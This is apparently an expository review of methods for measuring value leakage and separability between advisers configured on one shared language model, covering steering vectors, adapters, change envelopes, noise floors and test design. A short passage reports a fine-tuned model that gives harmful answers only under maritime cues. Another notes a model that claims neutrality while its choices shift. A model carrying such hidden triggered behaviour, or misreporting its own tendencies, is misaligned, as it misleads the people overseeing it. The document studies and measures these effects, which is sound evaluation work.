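# Measuring Leakage and Separability Between Value Configurations of One Language Model

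## Configurations, leakage and separability

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time by computing what is likely to come next. The result depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer set in training. A developer can have one model give advice based on quite different values by changing the text or making a small addition to the weights.

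A *value configuration* is a specified set of values or character traits that a shared model should express while the configuration is active. A *variant* is the running model with one configuration active. Because variants share a model, one variant's behaviour can move toward another configuration's values even though nothing in its own specification calls for that. This movement is called *leakage*. *Separability* is how reliably someone can tell the variants apart, either from what they write or from the numbers inside the model as they write.

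The demand for many configurations comes from users who disagree. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) observe in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that requests for advice often have no single correct answer. Standard training still gives every user the same default. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) make a similar case for organisations, which want a model's decisions to follow their own policy. They estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights and ten language models each gave to 45 features of fair-trial cases. Agreement between the court and the models ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Telling the worst-matched model how the court weighed the features raised its score by 0.91. When they did the same with a German lender's credit decisions, all five models they tried scored 0.21 or below, so a model that readily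 adopts one policy may barely adopt another.

### Three advisers on one model

Suppose a developer runs three advisers on one base model. Adviser F puts personal freedom first, T puts tradition first and C puts care for others first. A woman writes that her parents expect her to take over the family bakery and that a firm abroad has offered her a job. F starts from what she wants for herself, T from what she owes to the family and its trade, and C from how either choice would affect the people around her. All three might still suggest that she spend a year abroad while her family keeps the bakery open for her, so a reader cannot tell from the recommendation alone which values produced it.

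The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values around a circle, on which neighbouring values tend to go together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. F belongs to the group he called openness to change, T to conservation and C to self-transcendence; a fourth group, self-enhancement, covers power and achievement. F and T are on opposite sides of the circle, with C between them. Changing one value can therefore be expected to shift others somewhat. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o toward Power lowered its score on Universalism (concern for the welfare of all) by 1.10 and raised its score on Achievement, a neighbour of Power, by 0.49. If a developer strengthens F and its answers also become a little more like C's, the cause may be that the two values are related, and the developer has to decide beforehand how much of that shift to accept.

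*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer, a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would, and a steerably pluralistic model takes on a specified perspective and answers faithfully from it. F, T and C are a case of steerable pluralism, so F fails at its task if it argues from tradition, even though a model that volunteers the traditional view beside the liberal one satisfies the Overton standard. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) adds that a steered model can move away from its default without taking on the intended perspective.

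### What the variants share

Each layer of a model turns every fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. The model computes new activations for each text, while its weights stay the same between conversations. Configuration methods differ in whether they change the weights or the activations, and leakage can occur wherever two variants share something.

The lightest method is a *system prompt*, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation. F, T and C then share all their weights and differ only in a few sentences of text. The model's defaults may outweigh the instruction, or the text of one configuration may still be in the conversation memory when another takes over.

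A *steering vector* also leaves the weights alone but changes the activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples that show a value and on examples that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the difference in later conversations pushes the model toward the value. For F, with $h$ the activations at one layer and $c$ a chosen strength,

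$$h' = h + c\,(\bar h_F^{+} - \bar h_F^{-}).$$

The examples can be few. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used five prompts for and five against each of 50 behaviours. Each adviser has its own vector, but all the vectors act on the same activations. If F's vector points partly in the same direction as C's, steering along one also steers partly along the other. In *Steering Geometry* (2026), Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues found that the side effects depend on how the researcher makes the vector. With methods that start from differences in activations, steering toward one value tended to strengthen its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and weaken its opposites. Methods that optimise the vector directly for the wanted answer reached the target about as well but shifted the other values less predictably.

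An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, up to a scaling factor, where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter adds about 524,000 numbers to the original 16.8 million, or 3 per cent. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained rank-64 adapters for eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one, on each of three open models. If the developer loads only F's adapter, none of T's adapter weights are active. F and T still share the base model and anything used to train both. *Open Character Training* used a single teacher model to supply the example replies for all eleven personas, so a habit of the teacher could appear in all of them.

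Training can instead change all of the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one example, character training, which aims to give the whole model one stable persona. With this approach, each configuration needs its own copy of the weights. *Conditional fine-tuning* avoids the copies by training one set of weights to behave differently according to a cue in the input, such as a tag that names the adviser. The variants share everything else, including the trained weights, so only the cue distinguishes F from T. If the model has learned the cue imprecisely, similar text may trigger the wrong adviser.

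Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared prompts, steering vectors and adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, using Schwartz's values. They measured how well the ranking of values in a reply matched the ranking in a real person's value questionnaire. The rank correlation was 0.13 for the unconfigured model, 0.34 with steering vectors, 0.37 with a prompt naming the relevant values, 0.38 with adapters, and 0.52 with adapters and the prompt together. A developer who wants a strong F therefore has reason to combine methods, in which case leakage can come from more than one of them.

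Those figures depend on an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's replies against a written rubric. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each value showed in a reply on a scale from 1 to 6. Its ratings correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.48), so small differences in the figures are weak evidence.

### Five claims that need different evidence

"F has leaked" can mean several things. In the table, the *baseline* is the comparison model for measuring change, such as the unconfigured base or a control trained on neutral material.

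| Claim | What it would mean for the advisers |
|---|---|
| Off-target drift: the variant has changed from its baseline in a way nobody intended | F answers questions about tax forms differently from the base model |
| Leakage: the variant has moved toward another configuration's values | F gives tradition more weight than its specification allows |
| Successful elicitation: a deliberate search brings out another configuration | Some message makes F answer as T would |
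| Merge interference: one adapter weakens or alters another on the same weights | Loading T's adapter beside F's spoils F |
| Separability: an observer can tell the variants apart | A reader can say whether F or T wrote an unsigned reply |

A model's decisions can drift without any leakage between value configurations. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) had developers declare, before training an update, the kind of input on which it should change the model's decisions, and then counted the changes on all other inputs. They call these changes leakage too, but in a formal sense that involves no second set of values. When they used LoRA to adapt a model to a subject area or a policy, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9 per cent of decisions outside medicine while accuracy there rose by 1.1 points,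 so an accuracy check would have missed the change. The decisions were mostly multiple-choice answers rather than advice, but they show how far the effects of a narrow update can spread even without a second configuration.

Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, tested a case closer to the three advisers. One frozen model served two clients with opposed aims, such as ready cash and long-term growth, in a single conversation. At each decision the model could choose the current client's option, the other client's or a compromise. The researchers counted only the 150 decisions that the model got right when it served the client alone. It departed from the current client's aim in 22.0 per cent of these and took the other client's option in 11.3 per cent. The remaining departures were compromises, which could reflect indecision or a partial shift toward the other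 client. Counting every departure as a full switch would therefore have roughly doubled the measured rate of switching. Interference also appeared when the model reread the whole conversation as text, so it can occur without stored activations. The clients had stated goals rather than values, and nobody has shown that advisers like F and T would behave the same way.

The choice of baseline also complicates measuring leakage. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found self-transcendence values the easiest to bring out, openness to change harder and self-enhancement hardest, and they conjecture that the model's defaults are already prosocial and cautious. If that is right, F's answers will drift toward the default as its configuration weakens, and so become more like C's. This is leakage by the behavioural definition, but it would happen even if nobody had ever built C.

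Leakage also does not imply that a user can draw out the other configuration. F might lean slightly toward tradition in every reply and still never reason as T does, however hard a user presses. The reverse case, in which ordinary questions reveal no leakage but a cue draws out different behaviour, is better documented. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes of which 20 per cent, all for fish or seafood, contained a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no harmful or malicious answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but did so 4.3 per cent of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7 per cent when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of the road trip in the ordinary version of the prompt. This behaviour was a by-product of training and not a persona that anyone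 had specified, so the result is closely related to an F that conceals T but is not an instance of it.

That model had a single set of weights, so there was nothing to merge. Merge interference also cannot occur between advisers that differ only in their system prompts, even if a clever message easily turns one into another. It arises when two adapters are active together. *SDO* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes separately trained adapters that mix up the features of different characters, and suggests that overlap between the adapters' main directions contributes to this. There is less evidence of interference between values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add the adapters or vectors for two values at once, and they concede that values in tension may partly cancel. Cancellation would leave F bland rather than traditional, so interference can also occur without leakage. Maiya and colleagues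 merge two adapters as well, but both serve the same persona and do not conflict.

Separability differs from the other four in that it does not show whether leakage has occurred. Gupta and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell which client a stated goal belonged to. It scored 0.982 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although the activations clearly distinguished the clients' goals, the model departed from the current client's aim in more than a fifth of decisions in the same set-up. Outputs can also be easy to tell apart despite leakage. Readers might recognise F at once by its brisk tone even as its advice moves toward T's. Variants that are hard to tell apart, meanwhile, may have leaked nothing. Maiya and colleagues report that their "loving" persona and their "flourishing" persona, which puts the good of humanity first,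 changed the model in broadly similar ways, as one would expect from two overlapping specifications.

### Values and private data

In an older computing sense, leakage means that private information reaches someone who should not have it. This can happen in shared models too, and Gupta and colleagues cite work that recovers private information from the stored activations of a conversation. Because a private fact, such as a diagnosis or an address, belongs to one user, an investigator can plant a made-up one in one user's conversation and search for it in everyone else's. That test does not work for respect for tradition, which is already in the base model and which F's own specification may allow to some extent. No single sentence from F can therefore prove that T's values have leaked, so the evidence has to be a shift in F's tendencies over many replies, measured against a baseline.

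*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), a privacy paper, proposes keeping each user's personal data in a separate, deletable component on a shared base. The outputs for different users had a similarity of 0.27 on one model and 0.35 on another, but most of that came from the shared base. The excess, which the paper calls contamination, was only 0.009 and 0.049. Measuring leakage between F and T requires the same subtraction. The paper's method of protection transfers less well because it relies on separate files with no shared mutable state. Separate files do not stop F and T from inheriting the same defaults or learning the same habit from the same teacher.

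## Deciding what counts as leakage before measuring it

Before measuring leakage, a developer must write down which changes a variant's specification calls for. Otherwise, the developer can excuse any result by deciding afterward that the specification permitted it. For example, suppose tests show that F gives more traditional advice than the base model about weddings and funerals. If the developer only then decides that F was always free to respect ceremony, the change no longer counts as leakage.

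Usama and Qadir close this loophole by requiring the developer to declare, before an update, the region of inputs where change is permitted. They call this region a *declared change envelope*. The developer publishes a hash of its description, a short fingerprint that anyone can later check against the declaration. Regulators already rely on similar declarations. The EU AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes that developers set out in the original one, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers specify modifications in advance. In both cases, someone needs evidence that the change stayed within the declared limits.

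### Footprint, envelope and leakage

Let $d_0(x)$ be the old model's decision on an input $x$ and $d_1(x)$ the updated model's. The *footprint* of the update is the set of inputs on which the two differ, and $\phi$ is its share of all inputs. For an envelope $E$, three further quantities matter:

$$m(E) = P(x \in E), \qquad \lambda(E) = P(d_0 \neq d_1 \mid x \notin E), \qquad \kappa(E) = P(x \in E \mid d_0 \neq d_1).$$

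The *envelope mass* $m$ is the share of inputs inside the envelope. *Leakage* $\lambda$ is the share of outside inputs on which the decision changed, and *containment* $\kappa$ is the share of changed decisions that fall inside. If $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of change inside the envelope, the total splits into two parts:

$$\phi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda.$$

For one of the medical updates, the envelope was medical questions, which made up 18.4 per cent of the inputs. The update changed 22.1 per cent of decisions inside the envelope and 9.9 per cent of those outside it. Changed decisions inside the envelope therefore amounted to 4.1 per cent of all inputs, and those outside to 8.1 per cent. Containment was only about a third, even though decisions changed more than twice as often inside the envelope, because far more inputs lie outside it. The envelope's mass, its share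 of all inputs, has to accompany any leakage figure, since an envelope that covers every input has zero leakage whatever the update changes.

Leakage in this sense is the *estimand*, the quantity to be estimated, and it differs from the total amount of change. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a check that approves an update without labelled answers if the old and new models disagree rarely enough overall. That suits a compressed copy of a model, which should behave almost identically, but not an update that is meant to change something. One company-policy update changed 23.7 per cent of decisions in an envelope of mass 8.9 per cent, so total disagreement would have reached 2.1 per cent even with no leakage. The check is also unsuitable for F, which the developer built to disagree with the base model. Accuracy is not a reliable measure of leakage either, because gains and losses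 outside the envelope can cancel.

### The noise floor

An unchanged model's decisions can also vary between runs. A server processes requests in batches, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on which requests share a batch. Because the hardware rounds intermediate results, a different order can change the result slightly, occasionally enough to swap two nearly tied options. Usama and Qadir reran their unchanged models with a different batch size and found that 0.71 per cent of decisions changed on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. A count of changed decisions cannot establish leakage below this noise floor. The medical update's 9.9 per cent was about fourteen times the 0.71 per cent floor.

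The floor, meaning the difference between runs of an unchanged model, depends heavily on what the investigator counts. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, ran a small Qwen model on 3,380 benchmark questions and then restarted it with nothing changed. The wording differed in 24.56 per cent of replies, but only 1.38 per cent switched between right and wrong. Sending the same questions in a different order raised the two figures to 29.00 and 1.72 per cent. The floor is also an estimate. Rane's three restarts, compared two at a time, differed on between 25 and 62 questions, and a test that took its floor from the pair that differed least wrongly failed the third run, although nothing had changed. Rane therefore advises at least three runs, some with the requests reordered.

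Software that fixes the order of additions whatever the batch can remove the floor instead. With it, all of Rane's repeated runs matched word for word, so any remaining difference came from the change under test. The software reduced speed by about 4 per cent, but the slowdown can be much larger. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), the same kind of software ran at 0.55 times the normal rate with 32 simultaneous requests.

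Decisions are easier to change when the margin, the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's favourite option and the runner-up, is small. By the *margin lemma*, an update that moves every option's log-probability by at most $\delta$, apart from any shift common to them all, can change the decision only if the margin is at most $2\delta$, because the favourite can fall by at most $\delta$ and a rival can rise by at most $\delta$. For example, if the base model gives "go abroad" a log-probability of −0.4 and "take over the bakery" −1.6, the margin is 1.2, so a configuration that moves each option by at most 0.5 cannot reverse the advice.

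The measurements fit the lemma. Usama and Qadir found that their medical and legal updates changed 50 to 60 per cent of near-ties but only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of decisions with a margin above 8. They also report *decisive leakage*, which excludes the close calls on which the old model is sometimes inconsistent. Decisive leakage was 8.6 per cent for the medical update, so noise on close calls explains little of the total.

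Low confidence does not explain every change, however, because the policy update also overwrote many confident decisions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), which compares six pairs of successive model releases, likewise found that the old model's low confidence only partly accounts for the answers that went from right to wrong. If F gives way to tradition only on questions where the base model was already undecided, a weak influence is enough to explain it, but the same movement on questions where the base model was confident would need a stronger influence.

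### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir tested models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from three families on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification queries from eleven domains. They counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's decision. They set aside 30 per cent of the queries for use before and during training and measured leakage on the rest. The main updates were LoRA adapters trained on 2,000 medical questions, 2,000 legal questions, or 2,000 news articles with a company rule that files science and technology stories under business. These updates kept only about 7 to 36 per cent of their changes inside the declared envelopes.

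The policy update did worst, partly because "business" happened to be option C throughout its training data. Between 82 and 84 per cent of the changes outside the envelope were switches to C, so the model had learned a rule about option letters as well as one about news. When the researchers shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent on Qwen and from 30.5 to 11.4 per cent on Llama, still far above the floor. Something similar could happen to F if, say, all its example replies recommend the first option the user mentions.

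A developer also could not have predicted the spread by reading the declaration. The researchers tried to predict which outside decisions would change from a language model's judgement of how well each query fitted the declared scope, and from each query's similarity to the training data. These predictions scored between 0.42 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. A short trial run of the training predicted the changes much better, scoring 0.85 to 0.96 in seven of eight cases. But a developer who widened the envelope to include the predicted changes would have to declare 19 to 40 per cent of all inputs to keep leakage at 5 per cent.

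Leakage did follow one measurable quantity closely, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the old and new models' probabilities on inputs outside the envelope. For options $i$ with old probabilities $p_0(i)$ and new probabilities $p_1(i)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_i p_0(i)\,\log\frac{p_0(i)}{p_1(i)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Across 256 trained models, the rank correlation between average KL and leakage was 0.94. Some connection is expected mathematically, because if the old model's two most likely options differ in probability by $g$, the decision can change only where the KL is at least $g^2/2$.

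KL still can't replace counting decisions. A move from 60:40 to 40:60 has a KL of 0.08 and reverses a decision, but a move from 99:1 to 90:10 has almost the same KL and reverses nothing. Among models with an average KL between 0.01 and 0.03, leakage ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 per cent. KL also doesn't show the direction of a change, so it would rise whether F moved toward tradition or away from it. Finally, KL has a noise floor, so it can be above zero even when the model hasn't changed. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* reports a KL of 0.17 to 0.22, summed over a text of 768 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), between runs of one model that differed only in the order of additions.

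### Anchoring an update to the old model

If leakage follows KL outside the envelope, a developer can try to keep that KL small during training. Usama and Qadir do this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ rewards the intended change, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average is over unlabelled prompts, normally from outside the envelope. They call this *anchoring*. The table gives their results with $\beta = 1$. For the medical and legal updates, the intended effect is the gain in accuracy; for the policy update, it is the increase in the share of science and technology stories filed under business.

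| Update | Intended effect, plain → anchored (points) | Leakage, plain → anchored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen | +2.2 → +2.2 | 9.9 → 3.3 |
| Legal, Qwen | +8.1 → +6.9 | 9.5 → 2.2 |
| Policy, Qwen | +82.7 → +84.3 | 21.8 → 1.6 |
| Medical, Llama | +1.3 → +2.5 | 15.9 → 5.2 |
| Legal, Llama | +8.8 → +11.7 | 15.6 → 3.1 |
| Policy, Llama | +83.1 → +83.9 | 30.5 → 2.7 |

With $\beta$ set to 1 or 10 as needed, all six updates passed a sequential test of whether leakage was at most 5 per cent, typically after a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled queries. None of the plain LoRA updates passed. Simpler remedies lost more of the intended change. For example, running the adapter at a quarter of its strength cut the policy effect from 83 points to between 36 and 45.

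Anchoring has drawbacks that the table understates. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the plain Qwen update gained 2.8 points and the anchored versions only 1.5 to 2.2. The penalty suppresses improvements outside the envelope as well as damage, since both count as leakage. The anchor prompts must have the same format as the inputs the developer wants to protect, because a penalty on ordinary chat text barely reduced leakage on multiple-choice questions. On Mistral-7B, no version reliably passed the 5 per cent test.

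A low average can also hide large changes in one group of questions. In a separate experiment, Usama and Qadir taught Qwen 400 false facts with anchoring. Overall leakage was 5.3 per cent, but the update changed 89 per cent of decisions on questions of the same kind about other people and things. A developer worried about F's advice on religious duty, for example, should therefore declare those questions a separate group and measure leakage within it.

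### Why open-ended chat defeats the count

The figures so far concern option letters, but the advisers write replies. When the same models wrote out their answers to multiple-choice questions, the noise floor stayed low, at 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. It rose to between 4 and 7 per cent for worked mathematics problems and short factual answers. For ordinary chat, Usama and Qadir collected replies to 2,000 opening messages and had an LLM judge whether two replies had substantively the same content. Re-batching the unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4 per cent of Qwen's replies and 11.4 per cent of Llama's. Adding a tiny, untrained random adapter altered 23.2 per cent of Qwen's and 27.6 per cent of Llama's.

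The plain updates altered 40 to 51 per cent, so they clearly had an effect, and anchoring brought Qwen back to about the level of the random adapter. Yet no update could pass a 5 or even a 10 per cent limit, because the unchanged model would fail it too. One different word early in a long reply can change everything after it. The judge also adds some uncertainty, as the researchers did not check its error rate against human readers.

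Value leakage can still be measured in chat. F may suggest a year abroad in one run and a trial month in the next, but put the woman's own wishes first both times. So a measure of which value a reply favours could have a lower floor than a measure of whether its content changed. The developer would have to find that floor by rerunning F unchanged and scoring the replies the same way.

### A declaration for F

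For a value configuration, a region of inputs is only half of a declaration. Usama and Qadir permit any change inside the envelope. F may certainly change its advice where freedom conflicts with tradition, but a move toward tradition on those questions is exactly what the developer wants to catch. The declaration therefore needs a direction and a size as well. Let $S_v(F)$ be F's average score for value $v$ on the test items, $S_v(B)$ the baseline's, and $a_v$ the rise that F's specification allows. Then

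$$L_{F \to v} = S_v(F) - S_v(B) - a_v$$

is the part of the rise that nobody authorised, and it counts as leakage if it is positive and larger than the noise can explain. The developer might set $a_v$ to zero for tradition and slightly above zero for care, which is closer to freedom on Schwartz's circle. For an adviser made with a system prompt or a steering vector, the time to settle these numbers is before anyone writes the prompt or computes the vector.

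A specification that does not mention a value leaves $a_v$ undefined. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, which studied language models imitating people. Changing only a person's stated appetite for risk also changed the colour of phone case that the model chose for them. They treat such a shift as an ordinary association if the description leaves colour out, and as a failure of control if the description covers it. When the prompt gave the person a definite colour preference, at most 3.6 per cent of test scenarios shifted by more than a preset limit, but 38 to 76 per cent did when the prompt said the person had no preference. Stating that "F has no view on tradition" may therefore be adequate as a declaration but a poor way to make F comply with it.

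Applying the method here also assumes a suitable reference model. For an update, that is the old model, since the new one should behave the same way outside the envelope. F and T are siblings, and neither is the standard for the other. If they answer a question about tax forms differently, at least one of them has departed from the base model, but the disagreement does not show which. They may also agree because both have departed in the same way. Usama and Qadir found that 74 to 85 per cent of the changes outside the envelope in their medical and legal updates also appeared in at least two other models with different training. Comparing only F and T would miss such shared changes.

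### Three baselines, three verdicts

The developer can measure F against the base model, a neutral control, or a sibling. A neutral control is a copy that has gone through the same process as F but without F's values. The following invented figures give the percentage of test questions on which each model's answer favors tradition or care.

| Model | Sides with tradition | Sides with care |
|---|---|---|
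| Base model | 30 | 60 |
| Neutral control | 40 | 50 |
| F | 37 | 58 |
| T | 80 | 55 |
| C | 45 | 85 |

Suppose F's specification allows no rise in either value and the noise floor is 2 points. Compared with the base model, F is 7 points higher on tradition and 2 lower on care, so it has leaked toward T but not C. Compared with the neutral control, it is 3 points lower on tradition and 8 higher on care, so it has leaked toward C but not T. Compared with its siblings, F is 43 points below T on tradition and 27 below C on care, so it seems not to have leaked toward either.

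Comparing F with the base model shows how F's advice differs from what users would get without any configuration. In the example, part of that difference comes from the training process, which made even the neutral control more traditional. Comparing F with the neutral control removes this part and leaves the effect of F's own material. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) uses both comparisons to test whether a model picks up a teacher model's fondness for something, such as eagles, from the teacher's paraphrases of other text. One copy of GPT-4.1 nano had no extra training, one was trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, and one was trained on paraphrases from a teacher with the preference. Only the difference between the two trained copies isolates the effect of the teacher's preference, because paraphrasing, filtering and training affected both.

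Comparing a variant with its sibling shows how far apart the two are, which bears more on separability than on leakage. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained one variant of Llama 3.2 3B to favour logic and another to favour feelings, and had each interpret indirect replies to questions. The base model called 23.9 per cent of the replies unclear, the logical variant 2.7 per cent and the feeling variant 72.4 per cent. The siblings are almost 70 points apart, but only the base model's figure shows that the feeling variant accounts for 48.5 of those points and the logical variant for 21.2. The gap also depends on how the sibling is trained. If the developer retrained T to be even more traditional, the gap between F and T would grow without any change in F.

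A neutral control is hard to make. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tests a method that attaches an adapter with an unwanted trait during training, so that the model itself picks up less of that trait. It compares this adapter with a random one of the same size and with one that carries an unrelated trait, such as writing in capitals. The random adapter made little difference, but the unrelated one still reduced the unwanted trait in several of the nine set-ups, so it was not neutral. For F, a control trained on recipes might lose some of the base model's caution about family matters because recipes contain none. A control trained on neutral advice in the same format, from the same teacher, would be a closer match.

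The developer therefore has to name the main baseline in the declaration, along with the permitted region and the allowances. Someone who can choose among three baselines after seeing the scores has nearly as much freedom as someone who can redraw the envelope.

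## Writing test items and choosing judges

The scores in F's declaration are averages over *test items*, each a prompt with a rule for scoring the reply. Badly chosen items or an unreliable judge can produce a difference between F and its baseline when F has leaked nothing, or hide leakage that users would notice.

### Writing the items

The developer starts from F's specification and, for each part, writes situations where following it would change the advice. For "Personal freedom first", these include the bakery question, a son who wants to skip a religious ceremony, and a couple who do not want a church wedding. The developer writes the scoring rule before anyone has seen a reply. For the bakery, a reply might count toward tradition if it treats the family's trade as a reason to stay. The developer writes a set of items for each configuration, so that every variant can later answer all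 of them. Messages designed to provoke F into sounding like T go in a separate set, because ordinary users seldom write them.

Test items must not have been used to make the variant. This rules out questions from the fine-tuning data and examples used to compute a steering vector, since a high score on those may show only that the variant fits its own examples. Paraphrases make the rule easy to break, because a test item is hardly new if training included the bakery question in different words. Ren and colleagues disclose a similar overlap in their study of persona prompts. Their 477 held-out cases combined 40 question texts with new settings, but 39 of those texts had also appeared in the cases they used to choose the prompts. Their second set of 200 items avoids the problem. A language model wrote these items from fixed specifications, without access to the tested models' answers, and the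 researchers froze the set before scoring.

The developer should therefore split the material by situation, so that every wording of a situation falls on the same side. Several wordings of one situation in the test set help check whether a score depends on phrasing, but they are not independent evidence. All 40 of the new items on horizontal and vertical layouts came from one template, so a quirk of that template could affect every one of them.

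A test item must also leave room for the configuration to change the model's answer. If the base model recommends the job abroad 99 times in 100, F can hardly recommend it more often, and a slight pull toward tradition may not show either. Of the five models that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B looked the steadiest, partly because it had strong default preferences between the options. When the researchers altered its attention in a way that weakened these preferences, the average shift in its choices rose from 0.188 to 0.429 on a scale from 0 to 1.

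Items on which the baseline's choices are divided are more sensitive, but measuring them reliably takes many replies. Ren and colleagues simulated comparisons with 100 replies per condition and choices near 50:50. The condition with the higher true rate came out lower 33.6 per cent of the time when the true gap was three percentage points, and 7.9 per cent when it was ten.

Before testing F, the developer should run all the items on the base model. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) did this with 600 questions about 50 invented users, while comparing an adapter trained on each user's history with a system that searched the history for relevant passages. Without either, the base model should have had no information about the users, but it answered 39 questions (6.5 per cent) correctly. It got 10 of 300 right when the history contained the answer and 29 of 300 when the correct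 reply was that the user had never mentioned the matter. Deng treats these correct answers as a noise floor, because without the check the memory systems would have received credit for them.

F would receive similar credit for saying that nobody should have to marry a person they dislike, which the base model would say too. Subtracting the baseline removes that credit, but items like this still dilute the average. If they make up half the set, a real shift of 10 points on the other half appears as a shift of 5 in the average.

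Deng's results also show why a test set needs items where the behaviour should not appear. The adapter answered 73.7 per cent of the questions whose answers were in the history but recognised only 8.7 per cent of the absent facts, because it made up plausible answers. The search system scored 35.3 per cent on the first kind of question and 99.0 per cent on the second, so a single average would have hidden that the two systems fail in opposite ways.

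### Neutral items and the neutrality gap

F's configuration should make no difference on a neutral item, such as a question about a tax form. Neutral items test what Ren and colleagues call *selective control*, meaning that changing one attribute of a persona should change the behaviour it governs and nothing else. Besides the question about phone cases, they therefore asked which of two sales regions the user would take on, one with variable sales and one with stable sales. Without that second question, a model that ignored the user's appetite for risk would appear perfectly selective.

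They measured the unwanted effect as the *total variation distance* between the choice probabilities for a risk-loving user and those for a cautious one:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\big|\pi(o \mid \text{high risk}) - \pi(o \mid \text{low risk})\big|.$$

With two options, $S$ is the change in the probability of either one. If the model picks a bright phone case over a muted one 70 per cent of the time for the risk-lover and 45 per cent for the cautious user, $S$ is 0.25. The researchers counted any value above 0.15 as a shift. They calculated $S$ separately for each order of the options and then averaged the results, so that opposite shifts could not cancel.

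Tests with the new items confirmed that stating a definite preference nearly eliminates the shifts, but stating that the user has no preference does not. With a definite preference, at most 1 of 320 comparisons per model shifted by more than 0.15. With stated neutrality, between 51 and 81 per cent of the 160 non-target items did. Ren and colleagues call this difference the *neutrality gap*. A neutral user may choose one colour more often than another, as long as the proportions stay the same when the appetite for risk changes.

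A test that uses only definite preferences would miss the problem, because the model can pass by picking whatever colour the prompt names. The table gives the average shift on 80 of the new items when the prompt states neutrality. The last column shows the shift that remained when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the description of risk while it compared the options.

| Model | Average shift $S$ | With looking back blocked |
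|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.505 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.400 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.295 | 0.049 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.253 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.188 | 0.034 |

Blocking also cut the intended effect on questions about risk to about 3 per cent of its normal size, so it is not a usable remedy. The intended effect and the leakage appear to take the same route through the model.

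The developer also cannot rely on asking a variant whether it is neutral. In 515 of 800 evaluations, a model reported the stated neutrality with at least 90 per cent accuracy, but its choices still shifted by more than 0.15. F could likewise say that it has no view on church weddings even though its advice about them has changed.

Irrelevant details in an item can also distort the intended effect. In another experiment, the models chose between two investment funds for a user with no colour preference, and the prompt stated that the brochure colours were random. Changing the user from cautious to risk-loving raised the choice of the volatile fund by 95.0 points when its brochure was vivid and by 69.5 points when it was muted. In the bakery question, a colourful description of the city abroad could inflate F's apparent love of freedom in the same way. It is better to leave such details out,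 because swapping the labels and averaging does not fully correct the distortion. On four of the five models, the averaged effect was still less than 90 per cent of the effect without colours.

### Pairing an item with a twin

Advice often has no correct answer, so it is hard to say what a single score should have been. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing two nearly identical items. The study concerns *knowledge leakage*, in which a simulated person's answers reflect information that the model has but the person could not. For each obscure real product or organisation, the researchers invented a twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. They discarded 697 of 1,158 candidate names because at least one model in the study responded that it recognised the name. The same simulated person then rated both items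 in each pair from 1 to 7.

If the persona knows nothing about either item, the two ratings should be about equal. The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item, and in a separate check of two models, with 96 questions each, the persona never claimed to know a real item. Yet across five commercial models, real items with a good record scored 0.324 points higher than their twins (95 per cent interval 0.243 to 0.407). This difference is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between expert personas' ratings of good and bad items.

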